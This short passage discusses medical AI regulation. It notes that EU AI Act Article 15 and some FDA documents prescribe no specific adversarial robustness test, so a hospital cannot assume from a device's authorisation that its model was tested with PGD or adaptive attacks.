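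Neither Article 15 nor these FDA documents prescribe an attack, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy for adversarial robustness testing, so manufacturers have to choose a test and justify it. A hospital therefore can't conclude from a device's authorisation alone that anyone has tested its model with PGD or an adaptive attack.
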